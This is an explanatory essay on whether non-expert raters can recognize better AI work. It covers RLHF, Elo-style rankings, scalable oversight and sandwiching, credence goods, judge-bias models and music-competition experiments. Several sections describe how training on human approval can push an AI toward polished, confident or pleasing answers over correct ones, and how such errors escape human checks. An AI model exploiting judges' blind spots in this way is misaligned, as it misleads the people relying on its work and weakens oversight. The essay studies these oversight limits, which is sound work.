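# Can non-experts recognize when an AI system outperforms them?

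## What it means to recognize better work, and why AI oversight depends on it

People who train, rank and supervise artificial intelligence (AI) systems often have to judge work they could not have produced themselves. Some are paid raters, some vote between two answers on public websites, and some are employees who approve what an AI agent has written. Developers use these judgments to decide how to change a system and how far to trust it, so it matters whether the judges can tell better work from worse.

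Suppose a rater with no legal training receives a forty-page supply contract and two AI-written analyses of whether the customer can leave the contract in its first year without paying a penalty. Analysis A is four pages long, with headings, and firmly concludes that the customer can leave under clause 14. Analysis B is half a page long and concludes that the customer cannot, because clause 22 suspends clause 14 for the first two years. B's conclusion is correct, but it gives the notice period as thirty days when the contract requires sixty. The rater must choose one analysis within ten minutes.

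Length, headings and a firm tone are surface cues, which are easy to perceive and may or may not go with quality. A careful lawyer might well write four pages with headings, so relying on these cues isn't foolish. Here, though, they all favour A, and B's advantage lies in how two clauses interact, which the rater has no training to see.

### Four tasks

"Recognizing better work" can mean choosing the better of two outputs, deciding whether one output is correct, ranking whole systems over many outputs, or knowing that a source is better than oneself. A judge who can do one of these may fail at another.

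Choosing the better of two outputs is different from checking whether one is correct. A rater who picks B has chosen well, but if the company then sends B to the customer as sound advice, the customer will misjudge the notice deadline. Checking an output requires a standard from outside the pair, which choosing does not. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, makes the same point about training data, noting that the answer raters chose is often not correct, only better than the alternatives they saw, and that sometimes every alternative is wrong. Conversely, anyone who can read could look up the notice period and establish that B contains an error without knowing whether B is better than A.

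Ranking systems can be easier than either, because errors may cancel out. Suppose one system writes the better analysis every time, but raters notice this in only 55% of pairs. Over 1,000 independent votes, the better system would still have about a 99.9% chance of winning a majority. That result depends mostly on the votes being independent. If the raters share a preference for long answers, their errors all favor the system that writes longer ones, and a thousand votes only make the wrong ranking look more certain. Even a correct ranking is little help in judging the next contract, since a system that is better on average can be badly wrong on a particular page.

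Knowing that a source is better than oneself is also different from knowing which of two answers is better. A club chess player who has lost every game to a program knows that the program is stronger, but may still be unable to say which of two candidate moves is best. The contract rater may be equally sure that the AI reads contracts better than she does. That doesn't help her choose between A and B, since the same AI may have written both, but it does bear on whether she should defer to the AI, meaning accept its answer without an independent reason to think it right. A senior lawyer could have the opposite problem if he quickly sees that B is better than A but is slow to accept that the system now makes fewer mistakes than he does.

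### Who is judging

A layperson is a judge with no training in the field, like the rater in the example. An adjacent expert is trained in a related field or genre but not the one at issue, like a divorce lawyer who reads the supply contract. An overtaken expert is fully trained in the field, but the system does the work better. These labels depend on the work being judged, so the best contract lawyer in the country is a layperson when judging a proof in number theory.

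Experts whom an AI system has surpassed can still check many parts of its work, and they will catch ordinary mistakes that a layperson would miss. But when the system departs from standard practice, they may not be able to tell whether the departure is a blunder or an improvement, because their training consists largely of standard practice.

Not everyone who trains AI is a layperson. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that start-ups pay white-collar professionals to teach their jobs to AI models. One such company, Mercor, says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language report on these workers. Hiring professionals doesn't remove the problem, which returns when AI outperforms them too. Some jobs also span so many specialties that, for most of the work, every available judge is an expert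 only in a neighboring field. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) addresses tasks of this kind, which exceed any single expert's ability.

### What a judgment is scored against

Checking whether a judge is right requires a criterion, an independent standard for scoring the judgment. The four main candidates all have flaws.

A measured outcome is the most direct evidence of which work is better. For the contract, it would be what happened when the customer tried to leave. But outcomes arrive late, and they also depend on luck and other people's decisions. Most contracts never reach a dispute, so the errors in a bad analysis may never be discovered.

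A quicker way to test whether people can recognize better work is to use questions with known answers. An examiner can ask about a contract whose legal effect is settled, or plant an error in an analysis and see who finds it. This works only for questions that somebody has already answered, and the answer key may contain mistakes. It also favours questions with short answers, which leaves out much of what makes advice good.

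For everything else, researchers usually use expert panels. Panels can weigh clarity, judgment and completeness, but their members disagree and may respond to the same surface cues as everyone else. Also, once a system is better than the panel, disagreement between them no longer shows which side is wrong.

Later success means how well a work or its maker did afterwards, measured by sales, citations, prizes or career. It reflects the judgments of many more people than a panel does, over a longer time. But success also depends partly on publicity and earlier success, and if polish helps a work sell, a judge who responds to polish will look perceptive by this standard.

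Any score has to be compared with chance level, the share of correct picks that guessing would give, which is 50% with two options and 33% with three. Guessing can look like skill in a small sample, since someone who flips a coin for each of 20 pairs will get 13 or more right about 13% of the time. A score reliably below chance level means that the judge is following a real cue that runs against quality. For example, a rater who always picks the longer analysis will score below chance in a set where the shorter one is better.

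When an AI is usually right, people can score above chance by always agreeing with it, without judging its answers. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a paper on human judges of AI answers, used two-option questions on which the AI was right 75% of the time. A participant who always agreed with the AI would score 75%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Overall accuracy can also hide the mistake that matters most in oversight, false approval, which means accepting work that is wrong or inferior. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right. A judge who approves them all is 75% accurate but lets through 25 wrong answers. A more suspicious judge who rejects 20 of the wrong answers and 25 of the right ones is only 70% accurate but lets through just five wrong answers. Which judge is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. The first is good enough for recipes, but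 probably not for dosages or code that controls other AI systems.

### Training on human approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that human raters, or a model of those raters, score highly. Lambert describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to answer users' questions. They then collect people's choices between alternative answers and use them to train a reward model, which predicts what people will prefer. Finally, they gradually adjust the language model so that its answers score higher on the reward model. In the contract example, the rater's click becomes training data for the reward model. No step involves checking the answers against the contract. If enough raters click on A, the reward model learns to score four confident pages above a correct half page, and the third step makes the language model more likely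 to produce answers like A.

The method relies heavily on recognition because it was developed for tasks where people can recognize the behaviour they want but can't necessarily demonstrate it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) set out this goal in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, and they also wanted non-experts to be able to do the teaching. In one of their tasks, raters taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by comparing video clips one or two seconds long. Lambert explains the intuition that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. This is plainly true of a backflip, since the viewer sees the whole result, but a contract analysis can look the same whether or not its author noticed a relevant clause.

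Some training doesn't use a rater. A computer can test whether a program runs or whether a mathematical answer matches the known one, and developers now train heavily on such checks. No comparable test can determine whether a financial analysis or advertising copy is good, as 凤凰网 reports, so AI companies have paid professionals to write detailed criteria for good work. Someone still has to recognize good work when writing the criteria, and again when deciding whether an answer meets them.

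### Elo ratings

Reward models and public rankings of AI systems both turn choices between pairs into numbers, and the mathematics comes close to that of chess ratings. An Elo rating, after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo, is a number for playing strength, or for success in paired comparisons, from which one can calculate the chance of winning. If one player's rating is D points above another's, then

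$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. With equal ratings, D is 0 and the expected score is 50%. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, and a lead of 200 gives 76%. A lead of 400 gives 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 91%, which is odds of ten to one. The international chess federation uses a lookup table that differs slightly from the formula: in its rating regulations, FIDE (2023) puts the figure at 92% for leads of 392 to 411 points.

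After each game, a player's rating changes by the difference between their actual and expected scores, multiplied by a fixed factor. Under FIDE's rules, that factor is 20 for an established adult player rated below 2400. Such a player gains 1.6 points for beating someone rated 400 points lower and loses 18.4 for losing to them.

Christiano and colleagues' reward model follows the same logic. The difference in predicted reward between two clips gives the probability that a person will prefer one of them:

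$$P(1 \text{ preferred to } 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}$$

Here R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips. This is the Elo formula on a different scale, with 400 rating points equal to about 2.3 units of reward. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, which accounts for careless clicks but not for a preference unrelated to quality that most raters share.

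Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous AI models and vote, runs the best-known ranking of this type. It fits one statistical model to all the votes together because ratings that change after every comparison depend on the order of the comparisons, as *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) explains. The results appear on an Elo-like scale, but unlike a chess win, which is decided by the rules, a win on Arena is a vote, and the voter may be anyone. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that the voting data do not identify voters and that one person may have voted many times. People also prefer longer and more heavily formatted answers, so Arena's default ranking has adjusted for style since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026), which describes a similar voting project.

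A rating gap between two AI systems therefore depends on both how much better one system is and how well voters can recognize the difference. If one system wrote the better analysis every time but voters chose it in only 55% of cases, it would lead by only 35 rating points.

### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight methods are meant to let weaker judges accurately supervise more capable AI systems. The term originally referred to the problem of limited supervision time. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) discussed an office-cleaning robot whose supervisor has too little time to inspect everything, and proposed combining a few careful evaluations with many quick, imperfect ones. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) focuses instead on supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires.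 Proposed methods give the judge some help, such as a second AI that criticizes the first one's answer. But the judge, whether a person or a model standing in for one, still has to recognize whether the criticism is sound, or else it is just another persuasive text to evaluate.

Testing an oversight method requires a way to tell whether its results are right. Bowman and colleagues describe sandwiching, an approach the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers pick a task on which the AI is more capable than the non-expert participants but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the AI without expert help, and experts score the result only at the end. In a simpler version, known answers replace the experts. Either way, someone already has the right answer. The eventual purpose is to supervise systems that outperform the best experts, so the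 method has to prove reliable on easier tasks and then keep working on harder ones where nobody can score the results directly.

In practice, reviewers may first face the older problem of having too much work to check. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, report that AI writes at least 75% of the new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They argue that the volume could overwhelm human reviewers long before the work becomes too difficult for experts to understand. They found no documented case of a leading laboratory using scalable oversight methods of this kind in production.

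## What theory says a weaker judge can and cannot detect

Scalable oversight depends on judges being able to check at least some work that they couldn't have produced, and often they can. A homeowner who knows nothing about plumbing can see that the tap has stopped dripping, and a computer can multiply two factors or verify a formal proof far faster than anyone could find the factors or the proof. Economists, philosophers and statisticians have worked out some of the limits on what such judges can check.

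### When checking is easier than producing

Someone checking an answer can usually test that one answer instead of searching through many possibilities, as its producer had to. In the contract example, a rater with no legal training might never have found the two relevant clauses in forty pages. Analysis B cites them, so she can read clause 22 herself. If the wording is plain, she may see within minutes that analysis A is missing something, even though it is longer and more confidently written.

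She can't establish so quickly that B's conclusion is right, because that also requires that no other clause gives the customer a way out. She can't learn that from any single passage. She would have to search the whole contract, with enough training to recognize an exit clause. Claims that a program has no security holes, or that a patient has no second illness, are hard to check for the same reason. One counterexample refutes such a claim, so a judge can often confirm that work is wrong much more easily than she can confirm that it is right.

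A second reason for optimism is that people know more than they can put into words. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, notes that people are much better at recognizing a word they have seen before than at recalling it. He argues that an AI system trained on human judgments can learn such unspoken knowledge, and that developers can then use it in ways the judges could not. In one of his examples, a model was trained on people's ratings of summaries, and people preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time.

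Cunningham cautions that the human writers may not have been aiming for the qualities the raters were told to reward. The 70% figure also counts preferences, which the training targeted, so it doesn't show that the summaries were better by an independent criterion. And if producing good work and recognizing it take the same skill, as the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning claimed, the people who most need to judge work because they can't do it well themselves may be the worst at judging it.

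### Work whose quality stays hidden from the buyer

A judge who can't assess a piece of work in advance may still learn from how it turns out. Economists classify goods by when, if ever, buyers can judge their quality. Phillip Nelson (1970) distinguished search goods, which buyers can assess before paying, from experience goods, which they can assess only through use. Dulleck and Kerschbamer, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give clothes as an example of the first and wine as an example of the second. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality the buyer can't judge even afterwards.

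In the standard example, a broken-down car needs only a small adjustment, but the mechanic replaces the engine. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) explains that the customer can observe only whether the problem is gone. If the car runs, he can't tell whether he got the right repair or one far larger than he needed, and he may not know whether the mechanic did the work on the bill. Insufficient repairs are easier to notice because the car still won't start.

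The contract analysis is a credence good too. *Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis, and Subjective Evaluation* (2014) lists legal and medical advice as classic cases. Customers discover some mistakes in such advice but not others. A customer who follows analysis A and leaves under clause 14 will probably learn of the mistake from the supplier's lawyers. But a customer wrongly told that they couldn't leave would stay, pay for another year and never discover the error. A rater who learned only from complaints would therefore come to prefer overcautious advice.

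Some evidence suggests that buyers are worse off when they cannot judge what a seller recommends. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. This gap is consistent with sellers recommending less to people who can judge the recommendation, but it does not cleanly measure unnecessary operations, because doctors' families may differ from other patients in health or in attitudes to surgery.

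Markets have developed partial remedies. A customer who asks for the replaced part can confirm that the mechanic replaced something, and a warranty makes the seller pay when a repair fails. Doctors who can't sell the drugs they prescribe don't profit from prescribing too much. Possible counterparts for AI include a complete log of an agent's actions and legal liability for its developer. But a log that proves an agent rewrote 4,000 lines of code doesn't show that the job required it, and liability helps only when somebody notices the failure.

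Competition between sellers doesn't reliably solve the problem either. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, the market can keep sellers honest only under several conditions. One is that customers can verify which service they received, or that the law protects them from getting too little. *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) models customers who can't assess a service before or after buying it, and finds no equilibrium without fraud. *Trust, but Verify* (Kim, 2025) lets the buyer pay to check the expert's recommendation. When checking costs too much, the buyer gains nothing because he wastefully rejects recommendations. In oversight, too, a judge who cannot check may lose as much by rejecting good work as by approving bad work. Kim's buyer also gains nothing when checking is free, but there the reason is that the seller raises the price to capture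 the whole benefit, so this result has little bearing on judgment.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

A judge who can't assess the work might assess its source instead. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) considers a novice who hears two experts contradict each other and has no opinion on the subject that she would trust. He lists five kinds of evidence she might use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, third parties' appraisals of the experts (including credentials), signs of self-interest or bias, and track records. He was writing about human experts, and some of this evidence is worth much less when the source is an AI.

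Goldman thinks that novices can seldom evaluate an expert's argument directly, because many of its premises are esoteric, meaning that only experts can tell whether they are true. But if one expert answers every objection while the other repeatedly has no answer, a novice has some reason to think that the first knows more. Goldman treats quick, smooth replies as a much weaker sign, because skilled debaters and coached witnesses can have the same "stylistic polish" without knowing more. This sign is almost useless for judging language models, which reply quickly and fluently whether or not they are right. Unanswered objections are also much less informative, because a model can nearly always generate something that looks like an answer. The novice can still use the parts of the argument that she can check herself, such as whether a quotation is accurate.

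Credentials work for people partly because human abilities tend to be correlated. Someone who has passed a bar exam has usually also learned to read a contract carefully and to notice when a question is beyond them. That inference comes from long experience with lawyers. Nobody has comparable experience with a newly released model, which may pass the same exam and then fail at something a trainee would find easy. Examiners also can't certify abilities they can't grade. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves a general version of this limit, showing that the tests a judge can grade establish a minimum for a system's ability to draw distinctions, but never a maximum.

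A novice can often easily find out which interests might bias an expert. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug company sponsors. An AI system earns no fees, but its developer does, and training on human approval can bias the system towards pleasing answers much as a fee can bias an expert. A user can look up who sells the system but can't easily find out what its training rewarded. If every major developer trains in a similar way, switching to a competitor won't remove the bias. Goldman raises the same worry about human experts when a whole discipline shares a bias.

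He considers track records perhaps the novice's best evidence. She can score an expert without knowing the right answers in advance, because anyone may later be able to check a statement that only experts could assess when it was made. In 2000 only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to look up and see. Similarly, a person who can't diagnose an air conditioner can tell that it works again after a technician's visit. Repeated success on questions with many possible answers is unlikely to be luck, so the novice can conclude that the expert has knowledge she lacks.

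Judging by track record carries over well to AI, and in one respect works better than with people. Goldman points out that a juror can't collect the track records of two expert witnesses, whereas anyone with access to a model can test it on a thousand already settled questions in an afternoon. But credence goods leave no clear record, so the evidence accumulates for tasks like forecasting and chess and may not extend to legal advice. Records also go out of date. Goldman thinks it plausible that a proven expert's students have comparable knowledge, but developers have to test each new version of a model to see whether it keeps its predecessor's strengths.

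Agreement from other experts is the kind of evidence that Goldman analyzes mathematically. Let H be the claim in dispute, X the event that one expert believes it, and Y the event that a second expert does too. The two beliefs together support H to the degree that they are more likely if H is true than if it is false:

$$\frac{P(X \text{ and } Y \mid H)}{P(X \text{ and } Y \mid \text{not } H)} = \frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}$$

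The last fraction is what the second expert adds. Suppose the novice starts with even odds, and each expert has an 80% chance of believing H if it is true and a 20% chance if it is false. If one expert believes H, the odds become four to one, or 80%. If the second expert independently agrees, the odds rise to sixteen to one, or 94%. But if the second expert always follows the first, the last fraction is 1 and the novice stays at 80%, however many other followers she consults. The second expert's agreement also adds nothing if he only sometimes follows the first, as long as he is equally likely to do so whether H is true or false.

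Ten copies of one AI model are more like the followers than like ten experts. Asking the model ten times can expose answers that vary by chance, but a mistake built in by training will recur every time. Models from different companies are partly independent at best, since they are trained on much of the same text.

Researchers who use AI systems to label data face the same difficulty. The method in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) corrects for errors by comparing several imperfect labels, without any verified answers. It must assume that the labelers' errors are independent, given the true answer and observable features of the task. When that assumption is doubtful and researchers can collect verified answers, the paper recommends methods that use them.

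Goldman concludes that the novice's prospects are mixed. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues for giving up the problem but agrees with Goldman that a novice has little hope of settling the disputed question herself.

### Averaging judges who share a bias

Independence matters as much among judges as among experts. A simple model shows how much. A judge compares a better work with a worse one and forms an impression of the gap between them:

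$$\text{score gap} = 0.5 \times \text{quality gap} + 1 \times \text{polish gap} + \text{private noise}$$

The judge picks the better work if the score gap is positive. The polish gap is how much more polished the better work is, and it can be negative. It varies from pair to pair, following a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The private noise, which covers things like fatigue and slips of attention, varies in the same way, but separately for each judge. The weights are illustrative and describe a judge who perceives polish much better than quality.

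Polish and noise together have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. A quality gap of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the score, or 0.18 standard deviations, so the judge picks the better work 57% of the time, little better than chance. Larger gaps are easier to detect. A gap of 3 adds 1.5, or 1.06 standard deviations, and the judge is right 86% of the time.

If 101 judges score the same two works and we average their scores, the private noise mostly cancels, and its standard deviation falls to about 0.1. The polish gap doesn't cancel, because every judge sees the same two works and likes polish equally. The table compares this panel with judges who don't care about polish.

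| Judges | Correct with a quality gap of 0.5 | Correct with a quality gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| One judge who likes polish | 57% | 86% |
| 101 judges who like polish | 60% | 93% |
| One judge indifferent to polish | 60% | 93% |
| 101 judges indifferent to polish | 99% | Over 99.9% |

Adding a hundred judges helps no more than removing one judge's preference for polish. But once the judges are indifferent to polish, adding more of them makes close comparisons easy.

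The panel does more harm when one system is consistently more polished. Suppose system S is worse than its rival by 1 but more polished by 1. The quality gap lowers S's score by half a point and the polish gap raises it by a full point, so judges score S half a point higher on average. A single judge prefers S 69% of the time and is right the other 31% only because noise happens to outweigh that advantage. A panel prefers S almost every time, because averaging removes nearly all of the judges' private noise but none of their shared bias toward polish. When that bias favors the worse work, adding judges makes the panel more likely to choose wrongly.

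Whether extra comparisons help therefore depends on what varies between them. If neither system is more polished on average, differences in polish also cancel out across comparisons of many different works. But with system S, new pairs would repeat the mistake.

Polish can also be useful evidence of quality. If each unit of quality came with half a unit of polish on average, a single judge facing a quality gap of 0.5 would be right 64% of the time instead of 57%, and the panel would reach 69%. A judge has good reason to use a surface cue as long as it goes with quality, but the cue becomes unreliable when someone can add polish without improving quality.

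According to Cunningham, a system trained to imitate people can beat the average person partly because averaging people's judgments reduces noise. Noise is the only part of the error that better data collection can remove. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested this with a Llama language model as a biased judge. When the analysis ignored the judge's bias, choosing comparisons more efficiently raised the share of the true top items found only from 0.50 to 0.51.

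### How many expert labels a weaker judge can save

If developers had some verdicts they knew to be correct, they could measure a judge's bias and subtract it. These true labels are expensive because they usually come from experts. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) worked out how many of these labels a cheap judge can replace.

Suppose evaluators want to know how often a system's contract analyses are right, and an AI judge approves 80% of 100,000 of them. Lawyers check a random 200 and approve 90%, while the judge approves 80% of the same 200. The judge is evidently too harsh by ten points, so the corrected estimate for the whole batch is 90%. But the correction is uncertain because it comes from only 200 cases, and another million verdicts from the judge would not reduce that uncertainty.

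Dorner and colleagues assume that each answer is simply right or wrong, that the labeled answers are a random sample, and that the estimate must be free of bias whatever the judge's errors look like. Under these conditions, they prove that even an unlimited supply of judge verdicts can't make a set of true labels worth more than

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

times its size, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. Their main theorem then adds an assumption about ability: the judge is right at least half the time, but no more often than the system it is judging. In that case ρ² is at most ½, so the factor is at most 2. With such a judge, 200 true labels can do the work of 400 at best.

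Counting errors shows why. Suppose the system gets 90 of 100 answers right. A judge no more accurate than that makes at least ten errors. At best, it catches all ten wrong answers but also rejects ten right ones. A rejected answer is then equally likely to be right or wrong, so someone has to check it. Here ρ² is 0.44 and the factor is 1.8. If the judge instead misses five wrong answers and rejects five right ones, it is still 90% accurate, but the factor drops to about 1.25. As the system and the judge both approach perfect accuracy, the best possible factor rises towards 2 without passing it.

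A judge's rate of agreement with the truth, which developers often report, can therefore mislead. In this example, a judge that rejected one answer in ten at random would agree with the truth 82% of the time and have exactly the right average approval rate, but it would not reduce the number of labels needed. Even a judge with 95% agreement could overstate or understate a system's score by five points. Without more information about its errors, it can reliably rank two systems only if their true scores are more than ten points apart.

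A judge that grades systems by comparing their answers with its own can rank a better system below a worse one. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. System C gets those 80 right and five more, and system D gets the same 80 right and 15 more. The judge marks these improvements as errors, so it gives C 95 points and D 85. The more of the judge's mistakes a system corrects, the lower it scores, which is the overtaken expert's problem. As in the polish model, the pattern of the judge's errors matters more than their number. Dorner and colleagues found that a judge with only 60% accuracy ranked models almost perfectly when its errors were random.

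In Dorner and colleagues' experiments with models from 2024, the possible saving was usually smaller than the theorem allows. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, when judges gave plain right-or-wrong verdicts, the saving exceeded a factor of 2 only if leading models judged a much weaker one. On MT-Bench, which has expert verdicts on chatbot answers, it always stayed below 2. Dorner and colleagues note that their theorems also cover human judges, including crowdworkers whose majority vote is less accurate than the system.

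The limit loosens as the judge improves. With a standard correction method, a judge that makes half as many errors as the system can reduce the number of true labels needed by a factor of up to 4, and one that makes a tenth as many errors can reduce it by a factor of up to 20. So the theorem is no obstacle where checking an answer is much easier than producing one. It applies to tasks about as hard to judge as to do, and even there it assumes that someone can supply true labels, which becomes doubtful once a system has surpassed every expert.

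*Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) shows how developers can save more expert labeling when they only want to know whether a new version of a model is worse than the old one. When both versions give the same output, neither is better, so the developer needs no label. If they differ on 5% of inputs, experts don't need to label the other 95%. An AI judge can help select which disagreements experts label, provided the selection follows certain statistical rules. A biased or outdated judge will then waste some of the experts' time, but it can't invalidate the result.

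## What judges of music, wine and sport respond to: experiments with hidden cues and repeated samples

A judge's verdict doesn't reveal how much of it came from quality and how much from polish. To find out, researchers have to alter what the judge perceives, either by hiding a cue, such as the sight of a pianist, or by changing it while leaving the work unchanged, such as by giving tasters a false origin for a wine. They can also serve the same wine several times without telling the judge and check whether the scores match. Most of these experiments concern music and wine. Sport also provides long records of scores from panels whose members all watched the same performance.

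### Silent videos of music competitions

The best-known experiments are in psychologist Chia-Jung Tsay's 2013 paper, *Sight over sound in the judgment of music performance*. Participants tried to pick the winners of ten international classical competitions, mostly for piano, from six-second clips of the top three finalists in each. Some only heard the clips, some watched them without sound, and some watched them with sound. Random guesses would be right 33% of the time.

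*When eyes outvote ears* (Vogt, Gutzmann and Kopiez, 2026) reports that in one experiment, 185 people with little or no experience of classical music picked the winner 46% of the time from silent video, 29% from sound alone and 35% from both together. In another, 103 professional musicians did no better, with 47%, 26% and 30%.

Few participants would have predicted that people in the other experiments did best with silent video. When Tsay offered a bonus for naming the winner and let people choose which recordings to use, 58.5% chose sound alone. Another 27% chose sound with video, although that option reduced the bonus. Only about 14% chose silent video.

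The viewers seem to have responded mainly to movement. When Tsay showed the players only as moving outlines, viewers still identified the winner 49% of the time. When she asked another group which of the three players looked most passionate, they picked the winner 60% of the time, compared with 37% when she asked who looked most confident.

The main weakness of these experiments is that they score participants against a jury's verdict. The juries saw the performers as well as heard them, so someone who agrees with a jury hasn't necessarily recognized the better playing. In WGBH's *how to win that music competition send a video* (2013), Tsay says that the original judges "had actually heavily overweighted visual information at the expense of sound". If so, the participants who watched silent videos did well because they responded to the same cue as the juries, and those who only heard the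 music may have judged it better than their scores suggest.

Watching a performance could also give people real information about its quality. Tsay argues that passion and involvement are part of a good performance and are easier to see than to hear. To separate these explanations, researchers would need verdicts from juries that only listened.

Listeners who heard only the sound scored reliably below the 33% expected from guessing, so something in the sound of those clips drew them towards the losing players. One possible reason is that six seconds is a tiny part of the music a jury hears, whereas a player's manner may look much the same throughout.

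Adding sound to a silent video lowered the novices' rate of agreement with the jury by 11 points and the professionals' by more than 17, so the participants evidently used the sound when they had it. Tsay concluded that people depend primarily on visual information when they judge music, but in that case the sound should hardly have changed their choices. An article in The Conversation makes a related criticism, that most people may well judge music mostly by how it sounds and rely on looks only when the choice is hard.

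### Close and distant competitors

If looks matter mainly in hard choices, sound should be a better guide when one player is clearly stronger. Mehr, Scannell and Winner tested this in *Sight-over-sound judgments of music performances are replicable effects with limited interpretability* (2018). They first repeated Tsay's experiment with 375 people and nine of the ten original sets of clips. Tsay's result held up, though the difference was smaller. Participants picked the winner 39% of the time from silent video and 30% from sound. People who did well on a test of musical hearing were no better at picking the winner than anyone else.

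For a second experiment, Mehr and colleagues chose new clips and paired each winner with the runner-up, which raised the chance level to 50%. Viewers of silent video scored 51% and listeners 45%. Mehr and colleagues called this a failure to replicate because the viewers did no better than chance. Chiba, Ozaki and colleagues (2023) reanalyzed the data in *Sight vs. Sound Judgments of Music Performance Depend on Relative Performer Quality* and disagreed. They argued that testing whether sight beats sound means comparing the two scores with each other, and the viewers' score was reliably higher than the listeners' (p = 0.003), though still no better than chance.

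Mehr and colleagues also noted that a choice among three players can make judges look better than they are. Someone who can only spot the weakest player and guesses between the other two will be right 50% of the time, which is about what Tsay's participants scored when they watched silent videos.

The result changed in the third experiment, which paired each winner with a player who had gone out in an earlier round. The 150 new participants picked the winner 68% of the time from sound and only 45% from silent video. Participants could hear a difference in six seconds of music when the players differed enough. The quality-and-polish model gives the same pattern, since a large enough quality gap outweighs any likely difference in polish. Chiba and colleagues accept this result and point to a similar one in Tsay's supplementary experiments. When the clips came from youth competitions, where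 standards vary more, viewers had almost no advantage over listeners. Viewers scored 70% and listeners 69% on one set of clips, and 56% and 53% on another.

Chiba and colleagues then ran a registered report, meaning that reviewers approved the predictions and planned analysis before the researchers collected data. They showed 155 Japanese participants pairs of pianists and pairs of musicians playing the Tsugaru shamisen, a Japanese folk lute. For each instrument, five pairs matched first place against second, and five matched first place against someone ranked lower. The researchers made the same three predictions for both instruments: that the relative value of sight and sound would depend on the gap between the players, that sight would be more valuable when the gap was small, and that sound would be more valuable when it was large.

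The first prediction held for both instruments, but each of the others held for only one. Sight was a better guide than sound for closely matched pianists, but a worse one for shamisen players far apart in rank. For closely matched shamisen players and pianists further apart in rank, the two were about equally good, and additional tests confirmed that any difference was too small to matter.

Shamisen clips may offer less to see. Chiba and colleagues note that the players often wear jeans, move little and appear in front of a fixed camera, and that blind musicians founded the tradition. Three of the five supposedly weaker pianists had reached a semifinal or come third, so the gap between them and the stronger pianists may not have been very large. But Mehr and colleagues' American listeners had scored 68% on the same piano clips, and Chiba and colleagues couldn't explain why Japanese listeners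 found them harder.

Viewers who watched without sound may also have favored men. In the 13 pairs that matched a man against a woman, they were right 64% of the time on average when the man had won and 56% when the woman had. Thirteen pairs are too few to establish a bias, and the pattern varied from pair to pair. Some orchestras hide players' gender by auditioning them behind a screen. The economists Claudia Goldin and Cecilia Rouse reported in 2000 that orchestras hired more women after adopting such auditions, though critics have questioned their study.

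One experiment in Tsay's 2014 follow-up paper doesn't fit this pattern. It paired clips of top-ten orchestras with clips of regional or university orchestras, a gap that should have been easy to hear. Yet listeners scored 53%, no better than chance, while people who watched silent video scored 64%. Perhaps six seconds of an orchestra reveal little about how well it plays, or viewers recognized a famous hall. The paper's other experiments, which used clips from ensemble competitions, have been hard to replicate. *Musical Novices Are Unable to Judge Musical Quality from Brief Video Clips* (Wilbiks and Yi, 2022) found that novices did no better than chance with silent video, with sound or with both.

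Differences in camerawork or repertoire could have produced the visual effect in the earlier studies. Vogt and colleagues tried to rule this out with clips from four violin competitions. Within each competition, three players performed the same passage from a similar camera angle, and the clips ran 16 to 25 seconds instead of six. The 104 participants still picked the winner 50.5% of the time from silent video, compared with 35% from sound.

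But four competitions are a small sample, however many people judge them. If everyone picked the same player in each competition for reasons unrelated to the result, they would still have about a 41% chance of getting at least two of the four right. So the best evidence that the effect is real is its appearance with several different sets of clips.

| Study | Players or groups compared | Sound only | Silent video | Both | Chance level |
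|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsay (2013), novices | Top three finalists | 29% | 46% | 35% | 33% |
| Tsay (2013), professional musicians | Top three finalists | 26% | 47% | 30% | 33% |
| Mehr and colleagues, first experiment | Top three finalists | 30% | 39% | 36% | 33% |
| Vogt and colleagues | Winner and two other semifinalists | 35% | 50.5% | 38% | 33% |
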